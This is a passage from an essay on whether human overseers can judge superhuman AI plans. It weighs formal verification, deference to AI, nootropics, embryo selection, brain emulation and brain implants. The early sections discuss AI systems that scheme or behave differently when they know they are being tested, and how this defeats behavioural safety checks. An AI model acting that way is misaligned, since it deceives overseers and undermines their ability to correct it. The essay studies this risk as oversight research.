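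The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case, since its statement was short and already in Mathlib. Another recent Lean proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might well have assumed so.

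Checking a formal proof also doesn't check the explanation that people read. OpenAI formulated its Navier–Stokes result, on the equations of fluid flow, fully in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can be right while the written argument for it is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Similarly, an overseer who received a formally checked plan with a readable summary would have to remember that the check didn't cover the summary.

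The company might use Lean to prove that its successor model will behave well on every test in a particular set. Even if the proof is valid and the checkers are sound, the overseer would have to notice that behaving well on these tests is not the same as being safe. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can't make this kind of judgement. The document recommends the strictest checks for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI, but even then it assumes that the statement being proved contains no mistakes. Mathematicians have had more than 160 years to agree on the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

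### Deferring to AI openly

An overseer who can't check her AI assistant and always follows its advice is deferring to it. It might be better to say so and ask which AI systems deserve that much trust. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this approach in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* It defines deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Its case for deference is largely that it becomes less feasible for people to keep making those decisions themselves as AI systems improve.

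Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Augmentation mostly aims to help the overseer evaluate the plan, while deference relies on evaluating the AI system that wrote it. For instance, people could test how the system behaves on tasks they can check and study how that behaviour carries over to tasks they can't. Most real evaluation mixes the two. He also notes that automating research doesn't have to mean giving up oversight, because AI systems could do all the research while people watched the results and stepped in only when they saw a problem.

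For deference to go well, the AI systems must not be scheming, and they must do honest, competent work even when nobody can check it. Redwood Research doesn't expect the first such systems to be perfect. It hopes that good enough systems would make their successors more aligned and wiser, a self-correcting condition it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". It would start with systems no more capable than top human experts, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Given a good start, the Redwood author guesses that such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over competitors. He still thinks deferring in a rush poses huge risks, and would much rather have more time.

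That estimate has little bearing on whether the systems would start out well. The post mostly assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests very misleading. One of its examples is an AI system that behaves differently because it knows it is being tested, which is the flaw in the successor plan. Someone who deferred to an AI system would therefore have to solve that problem for that system, just as the augmented overseer would for her assistant.

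Open deference can even do better than augmentation in the simple model. Suppose an AI assistant misses the flaw in 20% of bad plans, and the overseer misses every flaw the assistant misses. If the company followed the assistant's verdict, it would approve 20% of bad plans. With the overseer in charge it approves 28%, because she also disregards a tenth of the assistant's correct warnings. She improves on the assistant only if she catches more of the flaws it misses than she lets through by disregarding its warnings. Suppose instead that the assistant missed 30% of the flaws and she caught a third of those. She would then approve 27% of bad plans, made up of 20% where both missed the flaw and 7% where she disregarded a correct warning. The assistant alone would have approved 30%.

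These figures assume the assistant is honest. If it were scheming, a company that had deferred to it completely would have nobody left to refuse the plan, while an overseer with a veto might notice something odd even if she couldn't say what was wrong. Redwood Research allows for partial deference, in which people rely on AI systems for some tasks and keep others for themselves. In the successor case, the overseer could leave the code to AI systems and decide for herself whether good behaviour on tests is enough to call the successor safe.

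## How much drugs, genes and brain emulation could add, and how soon

Drugs and genetic changes have an advantage over AI assistants, because the AI system that wrote the plan had no part in making them. But they help only if they make the overseer much more able. The drugs people already take to think better have effects so small that researchers have trouble measuring them, while strong intelligence amplification requires a gain of about 30 IQ points. Genetic selection could in theory add that much or more, but the people it produced would take about twenty years to grow up.

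### Stimulants and modafinil

Much of the research on nootropics in healthy people concerns three prescription drugs: methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine, which treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which treats narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a single dose of one of these drugs or a placebo, then did tests of memory, attention and mental control.

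Each result is the difference in test scores between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Methylphenidate improved scores by 0.21 on average and modafinil by 0.12. D-amphetamine also averaged 0.21, but its results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be zero.

The tests measured narrower abilities than IQ, but on an IQ scale the average gains would be about three points for methylphenidate and just under two for modafinil. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43 standard deviations) and sustained attention (0.42), and modafinil with updating information held in mind (0.28). Better updating might help someone who has to consider several parts of a plan together, but it is very different from noticing that an argument is wrong. The true effects may be smaller than these averages, because another 22 papers didn't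 report the figures that Roberts and colleagues needed, and many of those papers had found no effect.

Trials with more demanding tests are no more encouraging. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave 48 men a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. A day after learning 72 words, the men recalled about 21 of them if they had taken methylphenidate and 14 if they had taken the placebo. None of the drugs significantly improved logical reasoning, and modafinil had no significant effect on anything measured.

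Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students read four short texts on subjects such as Viking settlements and take an exam on them the next day. Students who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 6.6 out of 10, those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0, and those who took only placebos averaged 6.4. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

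### More effort, less system

Chess is closer to the overseer's work, because a player has to find the flaw in a promising move before making it. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017), 39 men played 15-minute games against a computer program matched to their strength. Each man played on methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and a placebo on different days. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. Players on any of the three drugs thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time.

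When the researchers left out the 183 games that players lost on time, methylphenidate and modafinil did improve the scores. In *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), an ECNP press release about the trial, the team's leader, Klaus Lieb, compares the benefit to having the white pieces in every game, which adds about 5% to the chance of winning. Leaving those games out somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because all of them were losses and a disproportionate number were played on drug days. But the benefit also appeared when the researchers adjusted for the length of the games instead. An overseer usually has more than 15 minutes, so the drugs might help her think more deeply without running out of time.

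A later experiment makes that hope look doubtful. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested 40 people on the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Packing the items with the most value for their weight works on easy versions, but harder ones need a systematic search. Everyone did the task on methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart. They had four minutes for each problem and almost never ran out of time.

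People worked harder on the drugs, especially methylphenidate and d-amphetamine. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They found the best solution about half the time, no more often than on the placebo, and the knapsacks they packed were worth slightly less on average. Each move added less value, and their first full knapsack was more random, as if they had stopped searching systematically.

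People whose moves had been unusually productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while the weaker ones tended to rise above it. One possible explanation, which Roberts and colleagues discuss, is that the brain works best with a moderate amount of dopamine and noradrenaline, two of its chemical messengers. A drug that helps someone who has too little could then push someone else past the best level. An AI company would presumably pick its overseers from people who already reason unusually well, and the drugs seem most likely to impair those people.

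Stimulants have a better record with people who are short of sleep. Modafinil could keep an overseer closer to her usual standard during an overnight emergency, but it would not help her judge a plan that she cannot judge even when rested. An earlier review also concluded that these drugs may lead people to overestimate how well they are doing. An overseer who feels sharp after working on the successor plan for longer than usual may be too ready to believe that she would have found any flaw.

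### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Passing a weak current through electrodes on the scalp does about as much as a stimulant. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults trained on mental tasks with either a real or a sham current. The real current improved working memory by 0.19 SD. The benefit was clear on tasks people had practised during the trial, but smaller and not statistically significant on working-memory tasks they hadn't practised. An overseer needs a benefit that extends to unpractised tasks, since she can't practise on the plan she is about to receive. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found that alternating current also produced small improvements across 56 studies.

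Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to induce currents in the brain. Xu, Nikolin and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Effects Following Offline High-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, reviewed 53 studies in which healthy people did mental tasks after a session. Pulse patterns meant to excite the brain raised accuracy by 0.12 SD. Results varied widely, and the reviewers judged 38% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. TsviBT suspects that magnetic stimulation might at most free someone from an unhelpful state of mind, and he doubts that it would raise the peak people sometimes reach without it.

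### Algernon's law

A general principle called "Algernon's law" may explain why these effects are so small. It is named after Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a while. As TsviBT states the law, if evolution could have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change is neutral or harmful for reproduction. So if intelligence generally helps people have descendants, any change that raises intelligence must either have some other drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

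Evolution could easily have raised our dopamine levels slightly, so we should expect a drug that does this to improve one thing at the expense of another. The knapsack experiment seems to fit this pattern, since people became more persistent but less methodical, although a single experiment can't establish a general rule.

The law has exceptions, and TsviBT's case for strong amplification relies on them. Some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors no longer do. A brain that burned more energy might have killed its owner in a famine, but an overseer can eat more. People also value things other than reproduction, and might accept having fewer children in return for thinking better. And engineers can use resources that were unavailable during evolution, such as metal wires and a nearly unlimited supply of electricity.

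The most important exception for genetics is that people can select more strongly than evolution did. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection is slow to remove the ones that do only slight harm, so everyone carries many variants that slightly lower their intelligence. Someone choosing among genomes could remove far more of these variants at once, and wouldn't have to invent replacements because the better versions already exist in healthy people. The disappointing results for stimulants are therefore weak evidence about what genetic selection could do.

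### Turning a genetic score into IQ points

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of a very large number of genetic variants. TsviBT starts from a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which he rounds down to one ninth. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that share, or one third. So a child whose score is one SD higher should, on average, have an IQ one third of an SD higher. In general,

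expected gain in IQ points = 15 × √(share of variance explained) × (SDs of selection on the score).

He thinks that laboratory methods could eventually provide ten SD of selection. With a score that explains one ninth of the variance, the expected gain is 15 × ⅓ × 10 = 50 points, or 3.3 SD. This would be strong amplification, but less than half of the seven SD, or 105 points, he wants. Getting an average embryo to seven SD would take 21 SD of selection.

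Gifted parents would close much of the gap to TsviBT's target IQ of 205. He estimates that genetic differences explain more than 70% of the variation in IQ. Suppose both parents are four SD above the mean and, optimistically, that 70% of their advantage passes to their children. The children would average 2.8 SD above the mean without selection and 6.1 SD, or an IQ of about 192, with it.

Because the score explains only one ninth of the variance, actual IQs would spread around the expected value with an SD of about 14 points. Even among children of average parents, roughly one in 20,000 would reach seven SD, compared with about one in a trillion without selection. A large programme could therefore produce a few people at the target even if its average child fell well short of it.

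Polygenic scores have also improved. Earlier scores explained no more than 7% of the variance, according to *Intergenerational transmission of attachment*, a study of twins and their parents. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that a newer score explains 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. With that score, ten SD of selection would add about 61 IQ points.

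### What embryo selection delivers today

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already pay a company to score their embryos, but this gives them far less than ten SD of selection. Embryos from the same couple are siblings, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. The SD of their scores is therefore only about 71% of the population's.

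On average, the best of ten embryos has a score 1.54 sibling SDs above the mean of the ten, or about 1.09 population SDs. Choosing that embryo adds 5.4 IQ points with TsviBT's score and 6.6 with the newer one. A reader commenting at Aporia, an online magazine, reports that the calculator from Herasight, one of these companies, gives about 7 points for the best of ten. A reader's comment is weak evidence about the company, but the figure agrees well with the arithmetic. The reader also cites an estimate that common genetic variants explain 33% of the variation in IQ, which would limit how good a score built from them could get.

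| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Gain from 10 SD of selection | Selection needed for 7 SD of IQ | Gain from the best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (earlier scores) | 40 points | 26 SD | 4.3 points |
| 11.1% (TsviBT's assumption) | 50 points | 21 SD | 5.4 points |
| 16.4% (newer score) | 61 points | 17 SD | 6.6 points |
| 33% (estimated limit for common variants) | 86 points | 12 SD | 9.4 points |

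These figures assume that the chosen embryo implants and that the parents care only about IQ. Most parents would care about health too. Herasight and a competitor, Genomic Prediction, also rank embryos by overall health, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The healthiest embryo usually won't have the highest predicted IQ.

Seven extra IQ points would make little difference to a particular overseer. They could matter more if a whole generation had them, because more than six times as many people would then have IQs above 160, and AI companies could choose overseers from this larger group. But most of them would be no smarter than some people alive today, and they couldn't judge a superhuman plan either.

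### Getting to ten SD

A couple would need about 10⁴⁵ embryos to find one that was ten SD above its parents' average. The better method is to select repeatedly, as breeders do, but with cells in a dish. In iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory would induce meiosis, the cell division that shuffles chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm, then combine the cells with the best scores and repeat the process. If each round gained as much as choosing the best of ten embryos, nine or ten rounds would add ten SD. TsviBT guesses very roughly that this could take a few months and cost $100,000, provided someone first learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture.

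The main obstacle is then giving the laboratory-grown cell the right pattern of chemical marks on its DNA. These marks help to determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm have a particular pattern of them. An embryo made from a cell with the wrong pattern may not develop healthily. Biologists don't fully understand what the right pattern is or how to produce it. TsviBT considers this the biggest bottleneck in the method he otherwise thinks will work. He also expects this method to be the most politically contentious, and the child can't consent to it.

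Even with that problem solved, the gain could fall short of 50 points, because some of what a polygenic score predicts isn't caused by the child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to high IQ may also own more books, for instance, so the score partly reflects the home. Choosing among embryos from the same parents can't improve the home they would grow up in. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the evidence, notes that scores can be substantially less accurate at predicting differences between siblings than between strangers, mostly for cognitive and behavioural traits.

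The size of the loss is uncertain. *Studying the relationship between intelligence quotient and schizophrenia polygenic scores* tested a score for IQ in families where someone had had a first episode of psychosis. The score's coefficient was 0.13 for predicting people's IQ, but 0.08 for predicting how far they differed from their family's IQ. These estimates imply a loss of nearly 40%, but they are too rough to rule out no loss. A 40% loss would cut TsviBT's 50 points to 30, while a 10% loss would leave 45. The newer score predicts differences between siblings better than earlier ones did, so its loss may be closer to 10%.

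Researchers also have no observations anywhere near ten SD, and probably nobody alive has a score even seven SD above the mean. The arithmetic assumes that each favourable variant adds the same amount however many others a person has. But if two variants affect a growing brain in much the same way, having both may add little more than having one. Some combinations that nobody has ever had might also be harmful. One such danger would be that the same variants raise both intelligence and the risk of schizophrenia. The study of psychosis families is mildly reassuring about this, since people with more of the variants linked to schizophrenia tended to have lower IQs than the rest of their family.

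The whole calculation is based on IQ, which TsviBT calls a "very imperfect" measure of problem-solving ability, but sufficient for this purpose. It is less certain that IQ is useful for finding good overseers, because they need to recognise bad arguments as well as solve puzzles quickly.

### Editing the genes of adults

Editing the brain cells of living adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. TsviBT's optimistic ceiling for the gain is two or three SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. About 250,000 people alive today should already be at least four SD above the mean, and a gain of three SD would take them to his target. If he is right about the ceiling and editing can reach it, adult editing might produce the overseers he wants decades sooner than waiting for children to grow up.

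He expects much less from editing genes in adult brains than from editing embryos, because many of the relevant genes do their work in childhood. By adulthood, some of them are no longer active, and some periods when the brain learns especially easily have ended. Many brain cells would not receive the edits, since it is difficult to deliver anything to billions of neurons. The editing tools also damage DNA. A laboratory can discard a damaged stem cell and use another, but a surgeon can't replace damaged neurons scattered through a living brain.

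Other ideas for adults are more speculative. One is a drug, very different from a stimulant, made of the few signalling molecules that put a child's brain into its fast-learning state. These molecules would first have to be found. TsviBT says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and the connections that childhood learning depended on may be gone for good. Another idea is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a dish and transplant them. The operation would be risky, and the new cells might not help if thinking is limited by long-distance communication in the brain rather than by the number of neurons.

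### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would go further than any drug or gene edit. Researchers would scan a human brain, simulate it and improve the simulation. An emulated overseer could run faster than a biological one, make copies of herself and inspect any part of her own brain. She could also repeat the same hour of thought with one thing changed, which would be a good way to find out what makes a brain work better.

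Speed alone would not be enough to let an emulated overseer judge a superhuman plan. At a thousand times normal speed, she could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but people can't judge such a plan even with ample time, and running faster mainly gives her more time. She would gain more if the emulation let people improve how she thinks, or if several centuries of study gave her a kind of understanding that several years could not, but nobody has been able to test this.

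Brain emulation is especially difficult because it has to recreate everything that makes a brain work, whereas the other methods start from a working brain. TsviBT says scientists have some understanding of what neurons do within a second, but not of the processes that take more than five seconds, which he thinks are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters here. Testing a complete emulation would be extremely expensive. Testing its parts separately would be cheaper, but researchers would have trouble knowing what to compare the results with.

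A partly successful emulation could also be dangerous, because it might think well enough to be a major advance towards AGI without being a faithful copy of anyone. TsviBT rates the risk of value drift as much higher for emulation than for the other methods. Researchers would probably get the deeper parts of the brain right last, because these contain more varied kinds of cells and circuits than the cortex. Those parts also have a lot to do with what people want, so the first emulation that reasoned well might lack the original person's motives, which were the main reason to use a human brain.

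### A child born in 2027

A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, but even someone as precocious as Einstein would need longer to become useful. Einstein published special relativity at 26, an age the child will reach in 2053. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the child will still be a baby. If OpenAI misses its target by ten years, the child will be ten or eleven.

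That comparison is too favorable to genetics, because a child born in 2027 could benefit from ordinary embryo selection at best, which adds perhaps seven points. The 50-point gain won't be possible until biologists can turn a laboratory-grown cell into a healthy embryo. If that takes them ten years, the first children will turn 20 in about 2057. Stimulants work within an hour or two, but they add a few points at most. Gene editing in adults and brain emulation wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up, but nobody can give a convincing date for either.

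TsviBT answers the worry about how long children take to grow up by saying that "we probably have time". He wrote that in 2024, and it is harder to believe now, though not absurd. Even if there is only a one-in-five chance that nobody has built a superintelligence by 2050, research on strong amplification could still be worth funding. But it would not help an overseer who has to judge the successor plan in 2028.

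A halt to frontier AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares want anyway, would remove the deadline if it lasted. The genetic route would need a halt of at least twenty years after the biology was ready, and probably nearer thirty to give the new researchers time to learn the field and do the work. A successful method for adults could shorten that a great deal. Anyone who expects a halt to be brief therefore has a reason to prefer adult gene editing, even though its maximum possible gain is smaller.

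AI systems might also speed up the biology. They could search for the right chemical marks on DNA, design safer gene editors, or work out what neurons do over minutes and hours. If they cut the ten years of research on embryos to one, the first enhanced children would turn 20 in about 2048 instead of 2057. The same help could also bring adult editing or emulation forward by nine years. Faster research favours these methods because they don't require waiting for children to grow up, which research can't speed up.

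An AI system able to do this might itself be hard to oversee. The overseer could be asked to approve its design for changing her brain, and that design might be a superhuman plan. But she would have an advantage she lacks with the successor model, because doctors could try the treatment on a few consenting adults and watch them for some years before anyone relied on their judgement. The wait would use up some of the time the AI system had saved.

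## What a brain implant can carry in and out

Surgeons can fit an adult with a brain implant in a few hours, so implants avoid the twenty-year wait that comes with genetic enhancement. People who can't move or speak already use them to write, talk and run a computer. But most of these people need a way to express thoughts they already have, while the overseer reviewing the successor plan needs to think of something she would otherwise miss.

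### From neural firing to words

When a neuron fires, its voltage changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. Most implants for paralysed people record from the motor cortex, which still produces movement commands even when injury or disease stops them from reaching the muscles. Neuralink uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads that carry the electrodes. The implant sends its signals wirelessly to an app, as Contrary Research describes.

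A program called a decoder turns the signals into cursor movements. To train it, the user tries to move towards targets on a screen, and the decoder learns which patterns of firing go with which movements. Users have to keep recalibrating the decoder because the electrodes shift slightly and the neurons fire slightly differently from day to day.

Decoding speech usually takes two stages, though Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) try to replace them with a single system in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*. First, a decoder estimates which phonemes, or units of sound, the user is trying to make. A language model then assembles the phonemes into a likely sentence. If someone asks for the salt and the decoder can't tell whether the last word began with an "s" or an "f", the language model will choose "salt" over "fault". This makes the output much more accurate,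 but it also means some of the words come from the language model's predictions.

### Counting the bits

Researchers compare implants by how much information the user gets across. If a user picks one of *N* equally likely options and the decoder gets it right with probability *P*, the standard formula for the number of bits in each selection is

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)].

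The first term is the information carried by a perfectly accurate selection, and the other two subtract the information lost to mistakes. Choosing one of 26 letters with perfect accuracy carries 4.7 bits. At 90% accuracy, it carries 4.70 − 0.14 − 0.80, or about 3.8 bits, so someone making one selection every two seconds would communicate at about 1.9 bits per second.

The formula assumes that every option is equally likely, which isn't true of letters in a sentence. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit once the reader has seen what came before. The same keyboard could therefore score 3.8 bits per selection in a test with random letters and convey about one bit per selection when its user writes an email. This makes bit rates from different tests hard to compare.

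### The best results so far

One of the most impressive results for speech comes from one man, Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. He has four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and his decoder has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to the reviewers' reports on Card (2026), *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*. Over two years of daily use without researchers present, the system was 99% accurate and let him work full time, according to Constantin (2026), *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. The same electrodes let him move a cursor by attempting to move his hand, which researchers had expected to require electrodes in a different part of the brain.

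Neuralink has the fastest reported cursor control. It trained a new decoder on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants. Much of this data had no labels showing what the participants were trying to do, so the decoder first learned recurring patterns in the signals, much as a language model learns from unlabelled text. Six participants set personal records, and one, known as P15, reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous record of 10.39 (Łysoń, 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, "50,000 hours of human brain activity taught Neuralink a new trick").

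This measures how quickly and accurately someone selects targets. On a grid of 1,024 squares, for example, each correct choice carries 10 bits, so P15's rate would amount to slightly more than one correct choice per second. Neuralink puts able-bodied mouse users at 8–10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). P15 can therefore point and click a little faster than most people can by hand.

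The new decoder may matter more for convenience than for speed. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration, and some now need only about ten. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. Neuralink hopes to pool all participants' data so that a new user could start with almost no calibration, but pooling has not yet improved live performance. Academic researchers have had some success with pooling. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a model that was trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans and improved decoding on eight tasks.

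Other companies are testing devices in people. Precision has placed its Layer 7 device in 68 people for tests during brain surgery, according to ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026). In an early report, three participants learned to steer a cursor with their brain signals after about 20 minutes of decoder training.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a large, late-stage trial that a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. The implant itself remains experimental, and the company hasn't said how many people will take part (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). More than 30 people have received the implant, up from 21 in January. The trial will test whether people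 with paralysis can control digital devices, and Dent reports that it is for people with ALS (*Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026).

None of this requires the implant to improve anyone's thinking, and nor does giving Grok a task by thought.

### Ten bits per second

Musk argues for merging with AI on the assumption that people think much faster than they can speak or type. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that thought itself is slow, at about 10 bits per second. It starts with an expert typist who writes 120 words a minute, which is two words, or ten characters, a second. At one bit per character, that comes to 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of 1,000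 options takes about 10 bits.

Finger speed might limit a typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-setting player needed roughly 5.5 seconds to take in his. That is 11.8 bits per second in a step that doesn't depend on hand speed. Players also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, whereas they should spend far less time studying if their hands were the bottleneck.

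| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Best performance in laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Cursor control by implant, best of three people in 2017 | 3.7 |
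| Cursor control by implant, Neuralink's P15 in 2026 | 11.3 |

The estimates vary about tenfold, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough guide. Even the highest is tiny compared with the billion or so bits per second that reach the brain through the senses. It is also below Musk's own figure of 100 bits per second for the fastest human communication. Musk therefore roughly agrees with Zheng and Meister that people communicate slowly, but they disagree about whether people think faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister call the belief that people do "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

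So far, implant performance fits their prediction. The best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The record has roughly tripled in the nine years since and is now about equal to the rate of the best hand movements. In 2024 Musk expected Neuralink to exceed the world record by orders of magnitude within years.

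But a participant who moves a cursor by attempting to move a hand may face the same limits as the hand. Neuralink has begun testing a different method, in which the decoder identifies the target the user wants and the cursor jumps straight to it. If people using methods like this reached 50 or 100 bits per second, that would weaken Zheng and Meister's view. If the record stays near 12 bits per second while the hardware keeps improving, that would weaken Musk's view.

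### Replies to the estimate

One objection is that Zheng and Meister leave out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he found their argument "pretty airtight". Judging a plan is largely a conscious task, so the objection gives little reason to expect a higher rate for overseers. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get past the limit.

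Angle, who leads Neuralink's competitor Paradromics, replies on behalf of implant builders in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He largely accepts that behaviour runs at 10–50 bits per second, but points out that reading a slow signal can still take a lot of data. A speed camera, for example, needs a high-resolution photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. More electrodes might therefore make an implant more accurate and reliable even if its user can't think any faster. He also argues that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, not just hear them described. That is a good reason to build better implants, but an overseer needs to judge plans correctly more than she needs a rich experience while judging them.

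Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream might exist, since all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies. He distinguishes what an implant can record, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what the person would confirm as their own, which can differ enormously. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its implant, using a benchmark it designed itself. It got that figure by playing sequences of tones to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brains, so the figure doesn't measure how fast a person could express their thoughts.

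The step from decoding to confirming is especially important for an overseer, because she may change her mind between the two. A decoder might detect a word that someone is only considering, or a preference they haven't yet decided to express. Suppose the overseer leans towards approving the successor plan for the first forty pages and then notices that the small models could not recognise tests. An implant that sent her verdict as soon as a decoder could detect it would have approved the plan before she noticed the problem.

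The number of bits in a decision also has little to do with how hard it is. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends a soliloquy on a single bit, "to be or not to be", and the overseer's choice is also one bit. Zheng and Meister's limit therefore doesn't show that she can't judge a superhuman plan, and she might still be unable to judge one if the limit were removed.

A faster link into the brain would save some reading time, but perhaps not much else. At 250 words a minute, a 50,000-word proposal takes three hours and twenty minutes to read. If the overseer then spends 80 hours working out whether it is right, an implant that delivered the whole text instantly would shorten the review by only 4%. She would gain much more if she could follow several lines of thought at once, but no existing implant makes that possible. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one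 at a time, and nobody knows why people are limited in this way.

### Writing into the brain

Putting information into the brain is harder than getting it out, because the electrodes have to produce activity that the brain can use. Newer evidence suggests that Zheng and Meister were too harsh when they considered retinal implants a failure. Their reason was that every recipient was still legally blind. Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, gave a newer retinal implant to 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read substantially more letters on an eye chart.

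Touch can also make an implant easier to use. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm by thought. When the arm touched something, electrodes in his brain produced a feeling in his own hand. He grasped objects faster when he could feel them, and his median time to pick up and move one fell from 20.9 seconds with sight alone to 10.2 seconds with touch added.

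Memory prostheses come closer to what an overseer might want. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson and colleagues recruited people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. Participants saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. The researchers fitted a model to how each person's neurons fired before they remembered an image correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on that activity. Memory improved by 37% over participants' usual performance in a short-term test, and by 35% after a longer delay.

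Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, tested a system on 25 people with epilepsy. It detected when a person was likely to forget the word they were studying and stimulated the brain only then. Recall improved by about 15%.

These devices strengthened memories that people were already forming, but didn't insert any new facts. A stronger memory might help an overseer keep track of a long proposal, which her notes already help her do, but it wouldn't give her ideas she has never had.

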